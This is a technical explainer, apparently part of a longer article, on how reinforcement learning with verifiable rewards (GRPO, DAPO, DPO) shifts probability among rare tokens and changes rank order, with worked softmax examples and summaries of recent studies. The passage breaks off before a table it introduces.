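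The most defensible version of the claim is that reinforcement learning redistributes probability among responses that the base model could already produce. This is literally true of any training method, because a softmax gives every response some probability, so the claim is informative only with a specified number of samples. In practice, the base model can reach a solution that it finds once in 200 attempts, but not one that it would find once in 10¹² attempts. Yue and colleagues' evidence supports the claim at a few hundred samples or more. The redistribution still matters, because raising a solution's frequency from one attempt in 200 to one in two changes what a user gets and can easily change which responses are more likely than others.

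The gain in accuracy and the loss of coverage may also have partly separate causes. Zhang and colleagues tested a hybrid that used the GRPO model's top token wherever the base and GRPO models' top tokens differed, and kept the base model's wider distribution everywhere else. With 256 responses per AIME problem, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the GRPO model solved 61.4%. A mixture of whole responses from the base and GRPO models, with the same pass@1 as the hybrid, also solved about 61.4%. This suggests that the new choices at a few positions produced most of the accuracy gain, while sharpening at the other positions removed solutions without improving accuracy much.

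## How policy-gradient updates move unlikely tokens

With a right-or-wrong reward, the ideal optimum keeps the probability ratios among right answers, but real training runs lose some of the rare ones, partly because of the path that training takes. GRPO is a policy-gradient method, so it improves the model in small steps along the gradient of the expected reward. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), policy-gradient methods without a second network for estimating values dominate current practice. The effect of one policy-gradient update on unlikely tokens follows from the softmax formula.

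### One update to one distribution

Suppose the model samples token a in a response with advantage A. The update increases A log p(a). Since log p(a) is the logit z_a minus the logarithm of Σ exp(z_u), its derivative with respect to a's own logit is 1 − p(a), and its derivative with respect to any other token's logit is minus that token's probability. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) sets out the same derivation for GRPO. If each logit could move independently, a step of size η would change them by

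Δz_a = ηA (1 − p(a))

Δz_v = −ηA p(v), for every other token v

A positive advantage raises the sampled token's logit and lowers all the others, and a negative advantage does the reverse. Each unsampled token's logit moves in proportion to its own probability, so the logit of an unsampled token with probability 10⁻⁶ moves by only a millionth of ηA. Its probability can still change substantially because the softmax also depends on the other tokens' logits.

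The table shows how a single update with η = 1 and an advantage of +1 (reward) or −1 (penalty) changes the five-token example. Real steps are far smaller but push in the same directions.

| Token | Start | Penalty on A | Penalty on B | Penalty on E | Reward on B | Reward on E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.454 | 0.796 | 0.696 | 0.330 | 0.484 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.086 | 0.204 | 0.531 | 0.286 |
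| C | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.070 | 0.091 | 0.133 |
| D | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.030 | 0.027 | 0.039 | 0.057 |
| E | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

The penalty on B lowers B's logit by 0.75 and raises the logits of A, C, D and E by 0.60, 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01. C, D and E still become less probable, even though the model never sampled them, because A's logit rises much more than theirs. A, the mode, gains all the probability that the other four tokens lose.

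*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) treats the logits of unsampled tokens as unchanged, which removes this effect. Under that simplification, the penalty on B would raise E's probability from 0.010 to about 0.012 instead of lowering it to 0.007. Most of these logits barely move, but the omitted change in the mode's logit determines whether the tail's probabilities rise or fall.

YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive a general rule for small steps. Let C₂ be the sum of the squared probabilities, 0.4342 in the example. An unsampled token's probability then changes by about

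Δp(v) = ηA p(v) (C₂ − p(a) − p(v))

After a penalty, an unsampled token gains probability only if its probability and the sampled token's add up to more than C₂. When the model samples B, only A gains, because it is the only other token with a probability above about 0.18. A penalty on A raises every other token. A reward reverses the direction of these changes, so rewarding a rare token can also raise other rare tokens, as the last column of the table shows.

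For very rare tokens, p(v) is negligible inside the brackets, so the update multiplies all their probabilities by nearly the same factor. The penalty on B cuts each of these probabilities by about 27% and raises the ratio of D's probability to E's only from 4 to 4.1. A temperature of 0.5 would raise that ratio to 16. The penalty therefore concentrates probability on the most likely token, as a lower temperature does, but it barely changes the relative probabilities of rare tokens.

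The update also does not reorder the tokens that the model did not sample. For any two unsampled tokens, a penalty raises the logit of the more probable one by more, which widens the gap between them. A reward narrows the gap, but small steps cannot close it. Only the sampled token can overtake others or fall behind them. For example, with a step of 1.08 instead of 1, the penalised B would drop below C. If logits moved independently, training would reorder the tokens it sampled and leave the rest of the tail in its original order.

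### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call the flow of probability to the most likely token the "squeezing effect". For a softmax classifier with fixed inputs to its last layer, they prove that a penalty always lowers the probability of the penalised token and raises that of the most probable other token. Whether the remaining tokens gain or lose depends on the distribution. They all gain equally if it is flat, and they all lose if one token holds most of the probability. The effect is stronger when the penalised token is already unlikely, which is why B falls in the table when the penalty applies to E.

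Ren and Sutherland's evidence from language models concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The pairs usually come from a fixed dataset, so both responses may be unlikely under the model. They trained models with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 such pairs and tracked the probabilities of various responses to 500 of the prompts. During DPO, nearly all of the tracked responses became less probable, including the preferred ones and paraphrases of them. To find where the probability had gone, they summed the log-probability of the model's top token at every position in each preferred response. The average sum rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs.

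A lower temperature would also make the top tokens more likely and most written responses less likely, so these curves alone don't identify the cause. Ren and Sutherland ran a more specific test by fine-tuning a model on both responses in each pair before DPO. If penalising unlikely text causes the squeeze, making the rejected responses more likely beforehand should weaken it. The probabilities of the other responses then fell more slowly, and after four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

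*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that DPO disproportionately suppressed already improbable regions in a 410-million-parameter model. Under the rule for a single position, all very rare tokens should lose nearly the same proportion of their probability. But a response that contains many of them has its probability reduced once for each, which may explain the difference.

### Penalties on the model's own samples

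GRPO also penalises responses, but it draws them from the model it is training, so most penalties land on tokens that the model considers likely. The average effect is easy to compute. Let A(v) be the average advantage of responses that continue with token v, and Ā the average over all tokens, weighted by probability. Adding up the updates for every possible sample, each weighted by its probability, gives an expected logit change of

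Δz_v = η p(v) (A(v) − Ā)

If every token received the same penalty, the expected update would be zero, because the frequent penalties on the most likely token, which flatten the distribution, would cancel the rare penalties on unlikely tokens, which sharpen it. The squeezing effect remains on average only if unlikely tokens lead to worse results than likely ones.

The formula also shows how rewards concentrate probability. Suppose A and D are right and the other three tokens are wrong, with rewards of 1 and 0. A and D both have an advantage of 0.36 over the average reward, but A's logit rises by 0.216η and D's by only 0.0144η. The ideal optimum would keep the ratio of their probabilities at 15 to 1, whereas the policy gradient immediately starts to widen it. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also observes that the model's top token gets the most reinforcement because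 the model samples it most often.

They tested the two kinds of update by training models on correct responses only, on incorrect responses only, and with ordinary GRPO, which uses both. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The last row shows results for a remedy they propose.

| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.8 / 76.4 | 14.2 / 68.9 |
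| GRPO | 41.7 / 76.1 | 23.3 / 69.5 |
| Right responses only | 39.5 / 72.5 | 20.6 / 67.8 |
| Wrong responses only | 39.5 / 80.3 | 22.5 / 69.7 |
| CaSP | 43.4 / 80.5 | 24.0 / 70.8 |

Training the Qwen model on wrong responses alone raised its pass@256 by about four points, while training it on right responses alone lowered it by about four. Peng and colleagues attribute the loss of alternatives to both kinds of update, and they found that probability still concentrated on the top token during training on wrong responses, though more slowly. But in these runs rewards harmed coverage more than penalties did. The squeezing effect is apparently much weaker when training penalises the model's own samples than when it penalises a fixed set of unlikely responses.

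The effect of penalties also depends on which tokens they hit. YSS and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics in separate runs, each keeping only one kind of update. They called a sampled token a "peak" if its probability was at least C₂ and a "valley" otherwise. Rewarding peaks was stable but soon stopped improving the model. Penalising peaks or rewarding valleys raised entropy until the output became random. Penalising valleys often helped at first but eventually produced confident, repetitive text. These results match the directions the formula predicts, but each run is an artificial extreme, since ordinary training mixes all four kinds of update. A mixture can stay stable where each kind alone would not.

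### A rare response must first appear in a group

A policy-gradient update can reward only responses that the model samples. A response with probability 0.001 appears at least once in a group of 16 samples with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. Over ten such groups for the same prompt, the chance of sampling it at least once is still only about 15% if its probability stays the same. If it is the only correct response the model can produce, any group without it contains no successes, so all the advantages in that group are zero and it contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

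When a rare correct response is sampled, GRPO can strongly reinforce it. Suppose it is the only success in a group of 16. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, its advantage is 3.87, while each wrong response has an advantage of −0.26. A rare correct response fares much worse when the group also contains common correct responses.

To see why, suppose 16 responses of equal length each begin with one of the five tokens. Ten begin with A and are correct, one begins with E and is correct, and five begin with B and are wrong. The average reward is 0.6875, so before any scaling each correct response has an advantage of 0.3125 and each wrong one has −0.6875. Advantages within a group always sum to zero, which cancels the −ηA p(v) terms at a position that all the responses share. Each logit then moves by η times the sum of the advantages of the responses that used its token,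 which is 3.125η for A, 0.3125η for E, −3.4375η for B, and zero for C and D.

With η = 0.1, the new probabilities are 0.715, 0.154, 0.087, 0.035 and 0.0090. Token E was correct, but its probability fell by 10% because the ten rewards for A outweighed the single reward for E.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, measured a bias of this kind in formal theorem proving, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. They trained a prover with GRPO on 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each. For the first 800 theorems, they ranked each theorem's proofs by probability under the base model and checked whether training had made the correct ones more probable. GRPO usually raised the probability of the highest-ranked correct proofs but almost never that of the lowest-ranked. On 200 held-out theorems, the trained model did much better than the base model with up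 to about 16 samples but worse with large numbers of samples (the maximum tested was 512).

He et al. suspect that the optimiser causes the bias towards likely proofs, because nothing in GRPO's objective favours them. The ten-to-one example suggests that the softmax and unequal sampling are a simpler contributing cause. They can produce the bias on their own, even if perfectly optimising the objective would not.

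### How the clip limits a rare token

GRPO often takes several gradient steps on the same batch of responses. To keep the model from moving too far from the version that generated them, it uses the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability at sampling time, and maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

The clip function holds ρ between its two limits. For a token with a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once ρ exceeds 1 + ε, so the token's own reward stops raising its probability. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, this happens to a token sampled at a probability of 0.01 once it passes 0.012. A token sampled at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, so the upper limit can't affect it or any other token that starts above about 0.83.

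Rare tokens also reach the clipping limit sooner. For small steps, the relative increase in a rewarded token's probability is about ηA(1 − 2p(a) + C₂). With ηA = 0.01, token E's probability grows by 1.4%, whereas that of a token at 0.9 with one alternative at 0.1 grows by 0.02%. YSS and colleagues found the same pattern in a training run, where the ratios varied far more among low-probability tokens, so the clip removed their updates most often.

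Some training setups raise the upper limit separately from the lower one. With an upper limit of 0.28, the token at 0.01 can rise to 0.0128 before the clip removes its gradient. The limit resets with each batch, so a token could rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 batches under a clip of 0.2, or 16 under 0.28, if the model sampled and rewarded it every time. But at a probability of 0.01, it would initially appear in only about 15% of groups of 16, so sampling may limit its rise more than the clip does. If the trainer takes only one step per batch, ρ is exactly 1 when it computes the gradient, and the clip has no effect.

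The clip can also help rare responses. When He and colleagues made two or three passes over each batch instead of one, rare correct proofs gained more. They think common proofs hit the limit during the first pass, so later passes act on the rare ones. With isolated tokens, by contrast, the rare ones hit the limit first. Common proofs may rise faster because they resemble one another, so rewarding one also raises the others.

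### Why shared parameters rearrange the tail

The calculations so far treat each logit as an independent parameter, but a network has no separate parameter for each token in each context. Each logit is the inner product of the context's vector h and the token's vector w_v. An update changes both kinds of vector, and each change affects the logits of tokens other than the one sampled.

Changing the token vectors carries an update to other contexts. If the model samples token a in context 1, the step changes each token's vector by a multiple of h₁, and so its logit in context 2 changes by

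ηA (1 − p₁(a)) (h₁ · h₂) for token a

−ηA p₁(v) (h₁ · h₂) for every other token v

The shift in context 2 depends on the token probabilities in context 1, not on how likely the token is in context 2. Suppose token a has a probability of 0.25 in context 1 and 0.0001 in context 2, and the inner product h₁ · h₂ is 0.5. With ηA = 1, rewarding the token in context 1 raises its logit in context 2 by 0.375, making it about 45% more likely relative to tokens that are negligible in both. Under the direct rule, the logit of an unsampled token with probability 0.0001 would change by only 0.0001. A few such rewards in context 1 can move a token above many others in the tail of context 2, even if the model never sampled it there.

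Changing the context vector h, by contrast, moves related tokens within the same context. The step adds ηA (w_a − w̄) to h, where w̄ is the probability-weighted average of the token vectors. Tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction to w_a − w̄ rise along with a, and those whose vectors point the other way fall. Rewarding "large" might lift "huge" over an unrelated word that used to be more likely, even if the model sampled neither.

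Because contexts share the parameters of the earlier layers, an update in one context can also raise or lower the probabilities of unlikely tokens in another. Ren and Sutherland write the resulting change in log-probabilities as a product of three factors: how the loss pushes the logits at the training example, how similarly the parameters affect the logits in the two contexts, and how the softmax rescales the result. In their supervised fine-tuning experiments, they tracked very unlikely responses to a given prompt, none of which was its target. Answers to other training questions kept becoming more likely, while comparable answers from the test set became slightly more likely and then less so. Random strings of words became less likely throughout. These results are averages over 500 prompts and come from fine-tuning, but reinforcement learning also updates parameters that contexts share.

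Sharing can also cause a penalty for a wrong response to lower the probability of a right one. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, applied a single GRPO update to each of many mathematics questions, resetting the model each time, and measured how the probability of the right responses changed. For some questions, it barely rose or even fell. Without the penalties, the gains on many of these questions were several times as large. The worst cases tended to involve wrong responses that were nearly right, such as one with the correct answer in the wrong format. These responses share much of their reasoning with the right ones and have similar context vectors, so penalising them also makes the right ones less likely.

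*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use search tools. It reports that right responses are harmed more when wrong responses are similar to them and when the wrong responses have low probability. The second condition matches the finding that the squeezing effect is strongest when the penalized text is unlikely.

But removing penalties altogether can also hurt training. For some questions in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, right responses gained less without penalties than with them. A model trained on right responses alone also scored 1.3% lower on average than one trained with GRPO.

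### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to give rare correct answers a larger reward. He and colleagues rank the responses in a group by probability and reduce the reward of correct ones according to their rank, by 25% for the most probable and hardly at all for the least probable. Wrong responses still earn nothing. With this "unlikeliness reward" and two passes per batch, training became more likely to raise the probability of rare correct proofs than of common ones. The model solved 8,065 of the 9,600 training theorems during a single run through them, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. On held-out theorems, the success rate improved substantially with many samples but fell slightly with one or two.

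These runs also used a KL penalty five times as strong as in the ordinary GRPO run. In a control run, the stronger penalty alone did little to improve results with many samples, so most of the improvement came from the new reward and the extra passes. Two or three passes without the new reward brought the number of solved theorems to about 8,000, but each additional pass added about 70 seconds to an update. The benefit looks smaller on an outside benchmark. A larger run with the new reward solved 50.6% of the miniF2F test problems with 128 samples, compared with 49.2% for the model it started from and 51.2% for DeepSeek's own reinforcement-learning version of that model.

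CaSP, the method in the last row of the earlier table, protects likely alternatives instead. For correct responses, Peng and colleagues spread a small part of each reward, between 1% and 5% in their 32-billion-parameter runs, over the few most probable tokens. For wrong ones, they strengthen the penalty only when the sampled token is the model's top choice, which flattens the distribution. They do this only at high-entropy positions; applying it everywhere cut pass@1 by 9.3%. In the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO lowered pass@128 from 75.9% to 71.6%, while CaSP ended at 76.5% and had a higher pass@1 than GRPO. On BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, CaSP recovered most of the loss, scoring 92.1% at 128 samples, against 86.8% for GRPO and 94.2% for the base model.

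Raising the upper clip limit is the simplest change, but it only lets a rewarded token's probability rise faster. It cannot help a response that never appears in a sampled group, or one that loses out to more common right answers. Changing the lower limit has proved risky. When YSS and colleagues tightened it in DAPO, a variant of GRPO with its own clipping rule, the change shielded many unlikely tokens from penalties, entropy rose, and training collapsed. Penalties on unlikely tokens also suppress nonsense, so protecting every rare token protects the nonsense too.

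Their method, WAPO, drops all penalties and learns only from responses that score above the group's average. It matched or beat GRPO and DAPO on mathematics and question answering, with the clearest gains where the other methods collapsed. This conflicts with the earlier table, where pass@256 fell after training on only correct responses. WAPO keeps GRPO's clipping and gives less weight to prompts that the model already solves reliably, which may limit how much more likely the top answer becomes than the others.

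All of these remedies work on responses the model has sampled or tokens it already ranks near the top. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that CaSP cannot directly recover a useful token from outside the top few, and they tested at most the top five. A token with a probability of one in a million will almost never receive a reward or penalty of its own, so training changes its probability mainly by rescaling the distribution and by updating parameters it shares with more common text.

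## What reinforcement learning does to rank order

Updates to shared parameters can change the order of tokens that training never samples, but the formulas do not show how often this happens in practice. Measuring it requires ranking the same options before and after training, and two studies from 2026 come closest to doing so. One compares next-token distributions in a large language model, mostly among the likelier tokens. The other ranks every product in a shop's catalogue and so includes low-ranked options, although its reward counts many good answers as mistakes.

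### Comparing two models on the same text

In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two RLVR-trained versions. One was trained using DAPO, with a raised upper clip limit and no KL penalty. The other, SimpleRL, was trained using GRPO under tighter constraints. Each trained model generated 32 answers to every problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME sets, using nucleus sampling at 0.7. The researchers then ran the base model on the same text and compared the two next-token distributions at each position. Because both models had the same context, any difference came from training.

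Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of two distributions, P and Q, with their average M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no tokens in common. On AIME 2024, the divergence between the models before and after reinforcement learning was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL. On average, it was highest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end. In a separate DAPO run on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the largest divergences grew faster than the rest, so the changes became more concentrated during training.

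This sparsity is consistent with the temperature account, because a lower temperature would also leave most positions almost unchanged. Language models are confident about most tokens of a mathematical answer. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and a single alternative has the rest, halving the temperature raises the top token's probability to 0.9999, a divergence of 0.003. In the earlier five-token example, where the top token starts at 0.60, the same change gives a divergence of 0.04.

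The order of the tail can also change while the divergence stays near zero. If a token with probability 10⁻⁴ and another with probability 10⁻⁶ trade places, the divergence rises by about 0.00006. The main comparisons were even less sensitive to the tail, because Meng and colleagues first cut each distribution down to the top tokens that together hold 70% of the probability. In the five-token example, that leaves only A and B, so the comparison could not detect changes to C, D or E. Meng and colleagues found the same sparsity using estimates of the full distributions, but a divergence over the full vocabulary still gives rare tokens almost no weight.

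Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports a similar concentration for Qwen3-14B. The base model continued 32 mathematical prompts greedily for 64 tokens each, and Verma measured how much reinforcement learning had changed each token's log-probability. The top 5% of tokens accounted for 49.9% of the total change. Changes tended to be larger where the base model was more uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Verma concludes that reinforcement learning changes the model almost only where it was choosing between continuations.

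But a lower temperature would also produce that pattern. Halving the temperature raises the log-probability of a top token by 0.32 if its probability starts at 0.60 and by 0.01 if it starts at 0.99. The correlation of 0.95 is between uncertainty and the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether the two models rank tokens in the same order.

### Which tokens change places

Meng and colleagues report the token ranks required for the order test at positions where the divergence exceeded 0.1. At about 30% of these positions, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token, so sharpening alone could explain the divergence. In the five-token example, halving the temperature leaves A as the only token inside the 70% cut, which raises the divergence between the truncated distributions to 0.11. At the remaining positions, about 70% of the total, the top token had changed,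 which no token-level temperature can cause.

Most of the new top tokens already ranked high in the base model. At these positions, more than 80% of the DAPO model's top tokens, and more than 90% of SimpleRL's, were among the base model's three most probable. Only about 5% of DAPO's had a base probability below 0.01, and almost none of SimpleRL's did. Meng and colleagues conclude that RLVR mostly selects among candidates that were already plausible under the base model.

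The researchers acknowledge that the few exceptions may still matter. Since at most 17% of positions changed noticeably under DAPO, fewer than one position in a hundred can have had a new top token whose probability under the base model was below 0.01. But a 3,000-token answer could contain up to about 25 such tokens, and each one makes the answer at least a hundred times less probable under the base model. DAPO, the stronger of the two models, promoted these tokens more often than SimpleRL. It also changed some positions where the base model had been confident, while SimpleRL's changes were concentrated where the base model was unsure.

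These counts all start from the tokens at the top of the trained model's ranking. A token whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand overtakes a large part of the vocabulary but is not counted. The counts therefore show that training reorders the few most likely tokens, but they provide almost no evidence about the order of the rest.

Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO twice, once with the usual upper clip limit of 0.28 and once with 0.2. The lower limit changed fewer positions and kept more of the base model's order at the very top. But across longer lists of top tokens, the model trained with 0.2 agreed less with the base model than the one trained with 0.28. Some tokens it ranked third were ones the base model had ranked much lower.

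Meng and colleagues point out that the model with the lower limit also had much lower entropy, so its third-ranked token often had very little probability. They interpret these promotions as side effects in the tail that don't drive what the model writes. That is probably right for accuracy, but the promotions are still a small piece of evidence that sharpening and reordering can occur together. The head of the distribution may look more like the original at a lower temperature while the tokens beneath it lose their old order. Updates to shared parameters are a likely cause.

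### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, Meng and colleagues generated text with one model and occasionally took a token from the other. They made the swap whenever the divergence between the two models' distributions for the next token exceeded a threshold, set between 0.03 and 0.1 depending on the run. The table gives results for AIME 2024. The counts exclude swaps that produced the same token.

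| Model writing | Tokens inserted from | Share replaced | Replaced per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Replacing a few dozen of the base model's tokens with SimpleRL's choices raised its accuracy to SimpleRL's level, and a similar number of swaps in the other direction erased SimpleRL's gain. Matching DAPO, which had gained more, took more swaps. Accuracy changed gradually as the limit on swaps per response rose, so no single token choice accounted for the difference. On AIME 2025, inserting 13 tokens per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7%.

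The forward result agrees with Zhang and colleagues' experiment on a smaller model. It can't alone distinguish the effect of a new rank order from that of a sharper distribution, because a token sampled from the trained model reflects both. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects with a control that inserted the base model's own top tokens, and the result points mainly to the new order.

The reverse result is harder to interpret. Most of the base model's tokens looked like reasonable substitutes for the ones they replaced, yet the answers went wrong. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that small differences in wording redirect the reasoning that follows. But the base model also chooses tokens more randomly at uncertain points, and that randomness may explain some of the collapse.

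In this experiment, both models sampled only from the top 70% of their distributions. All the accuracy that the swaps transferred therefore came from likely tokens and did not depend on any change training made to the order of tokens in the tail.

### Reinforcement learning compared with supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning changed the order of likely tokens more than reinforcement learning did. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B for five epochs on 42,000 examples distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and compared the result with the DAPO model. The fine-tuned model diverged from the base model at more positions than the DAPO model did, and throughout the response. At those positions, its top tokens more often ranked outside the base model's top three and more often had a low base probability. In a separate comparison with the same amount of data and number of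 steps, fine-tuning changed the weights about 2.4 times as much as reinforcement learning did in the 32-billion-parameter model, and 7 times as much in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, found the same contrast with a simpler measure. They had each trained model write an answer greedily, fed that answer to its base model one token at a time, and measured the share of positions where the base model ranked a different token first. The share was much higher for supervised fine-tuning and distillation than for reinforcement learning. The perplexity of the text under the base model also rose markedly with those two methods but hardly changed with reinforcement learning. Many of the tokens where the reinforcement-learning and base models disagreed opened an answer, such as "Alright",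 or changed its direction, such as "Wait".

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open-weight models with strong mathematical results and found that the gains transferred to other tasks in only some of them. According to Meng and colleagues, that paper also used token-level KL divergence and shifts in token rank to analyse the effects of reinforcement learning, and is part of a body of work that finds these effects more localised than those of supervised fine-tuning.

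The comparison doesn't isolate the training method, however, because the supervised models learned from text that other systems wrote, while the reinforcement-learning models learned from their own samples. A model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 will write in a style to which its base model assigns low probability. Since each comparison uses the trained model's own text, the two models' rankings will differ more often, regardless of the loss function. Cai and colleagues' data on weights suggest that the source of the text matters a great deal. The average size of the weight update was 21.24 for ordinary distillation but 1.46 for on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text. But these figures come from different base models, and a large change in weights may not change the ranking much.

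### Ranking a whole catalogue

Ordinary text allows too many responses to rank them all. In *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a task where a complete ranking is possible. Their model, built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, predicts which product a user will choose next. Each product has a three-token identifier, and similar products share their leading tokens. A product's probability is the probability that the model generates its identifier given the user's recent products. The Office dataset, drawn from Amazon reviews, has 3,459 products, so the researchers could compute the probability of each one and find the exact rank of the product the user chose.

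GRPO started from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on users' histories. For each user, it sampled 16 different products, concentrating on those the model ranked highest, and rewarded the one that matched the log. If none matched, every advantage was zero, but if one did, the other 15 received negative advantages.

Chen and colleagues measured hit@K, the share of test users whose next product was among the K most probable. Unlike pass@k, it depends only on rank and involves no sampling. After reinforcement learning, hit@10 on Office rose by 0.44 percentage points, while hit@50 fell by 1.52 and hit@500 by 5.14, from 52.8% to 47.7%. The next table groups the Office test cases by the rank of the user's next product before reinforcement learning.

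| Rank before | Median before | Median after | Share that fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 13% |
| 2–10 | 4 | 3 | 42% |
| 11–50 | 26 | 44 | 62% |
| 51–100 | 72 | 136 | 64% |
| 101–200 | 146 | 262 | 65% |
| 201–500 | 326 | 497 | 63% |
| Over 500 | 1,573 | 1,563 | 44% |

Rankings worsened most for products in the middle of the list, which the model had rated plausible but not placed at the top. Some of this pattern would appear after any disturbance, since a product at rank 72 of 3,459 has much more room to fall than to rise. The change in hit@500 avoids that problem because it counts products that enter the top 500 as well as those that leave. Of the chosen products that had been in the top 500, 22% dropped out, or about 11.6% of all test cases. In about 6.5% of cases, the chosen product moved in.

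Rearrangement was also much more widespread than the net loss indicates, because the hit rate can stay stable while the order changes a lot. On Toys, another of the five datasets, hit@500 fell by only 0.04 points, but on every dataset, between 14% and 22% of the chosen products originally in the top 500 had dropped out after training.

### Why a lower temperature doesn't explain the change

Training sharpened the distribution. On Office, its entropy fell from 6.0 to 3.1 nats, equivalent to going from an even spread over about 400 products to one over about 22. Chen and colleagues argue that this sharpening cannot have lowered hit@K, because hit@K depends only on the order of the products. It can fall only if the model now misorders some pairs of products that it used to rank correctly.

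The argument holds exactly when a power is applied to the probabilities of whole products. But each product is a sequence of three tokens, and token-level temperature can reorder whole sequences. One could check this directly by lowering the original model's token-level temperature until its entropy reached 3.1 nats and then measuring hit@500. However, token-level temperature does not depend on which products training had penalised, and the losses followed the penalties closely.

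In its ideal form, the training objective cannot lower the expected hit@K either. Let p(i) be the original model's probability for product i, and c(i) the true chance that the user chooses it next. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, product i earns c(i) on average, so the ideal optimum multiplies p(i) by exp(c(i)/β). If product a used to rank below product b and now ranks above it, its factor must be larger, so c(a) > c(b). Every product that enters the top K is therefore more likely to be the user's choice than any product that leaves. Since equal numbers enter and leave, the expected hit@K stays the same or rises at every K.

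Chen and colleagues used a β of 0.001. At that value, a product that starts with half the probability of another overtakes it if its true chance is just 0.0007 higher. Ideal training could therefore reorder much of the list, but every swap would be an improvement. Their training runs differed slightly from the proof because they also penalised highly ranked misses more than others. Even with a plain reward, though, comparing rewards with the group's average would give every miss a negative advantage.

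### Penalties on plausible products

The log records only one next product per user, so GRPO treats the other 15 of the 16 candidates as wrong, although they are the model's best alternatives and often what similar users choose. Suppose that printer ink is a candidate for many office workers but is seldom the product in the log. GRPO penalizes it repeatedly, and because the model uses the same parameters for every user, ink's probability also falls for users who will buy it next. If ink is not among the 16 candidates for such a user, no reward raises its probability again, and products that the model rarely samples for anyone come to rank above it.

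In the first of three tests of this account, Chen and colleagues kept only the positive or only the negative advantages. With positive advantages alone, the damage lower in the ranking disappeared and hit@500 on Office rose by 1.23 points, but the improvement at the top also disappeared. With negative advantages alone, hit@500 fell by 19 to 21 points. In this task, negative advantages both raise the right product above its nearest rivals and damage the ranking further down. Each figure comes from a single run in which the KL reference model changed during training, but the differences are very large.

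They then varied which products they penalised, using DPO, which compares the logged product with one rejected product at a time. When the rejected product came from the model's own top candidates, hit@500 on Office fell by 4.1 points. When it was a random product from the catalogue, hit@500 hardly changed, although hit rates at intermediate cut-offs fell by up to 2.2 points. Penalising plausible alternatives therefore harmed results deep in the list more than penalising random products did.

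The most specific test was a prediction made before reinforcement learning began. Chen and colleagues took the original model's top 16 candidates for each training prompt and added up the advantages each product would receive. They then grouped test users by the total for the product each user would choose next. On Office, hit@500 fell by 27.4 points in the group with the most negative totals and by 9.0 in the other negative group. It rose by about 3 points where the total was positive. The few products that never appeared among the candidates also gained. Random noise in the ranking could lower hit@500 overall, but the losses would not follow totals calculated before training.

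### Restoring the order

If the harm occurs among products outside the sampled group, protecting those products alone should prevent it. For every prompt, Chen and colleagues drew 16 products from outside the group whose leading tokens matched those of a sampled candidate. They rescaled the probabilities of these 16 to sum to one under both the original model and the model in training, then added the forward KL divergence between the two resulting distributions to the loss with a weight of 0.1. They call this term an anchor.

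Because of the rescaling, the anchor lets training shrink the whole tail. If products with probabilities of 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01 all fall to a tenth of those values, their shares of the total don't change and the term stays at zero. If the model instead squares the three probabilities, as halving the temperature would, the divergence is about 0.15. The anchor thus preserves the ratios between probabilities as well as their order. The ideal optimum for a right-or-wrong reward does the same among wrong answers.

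The table gives changes in percentage points from the model before reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

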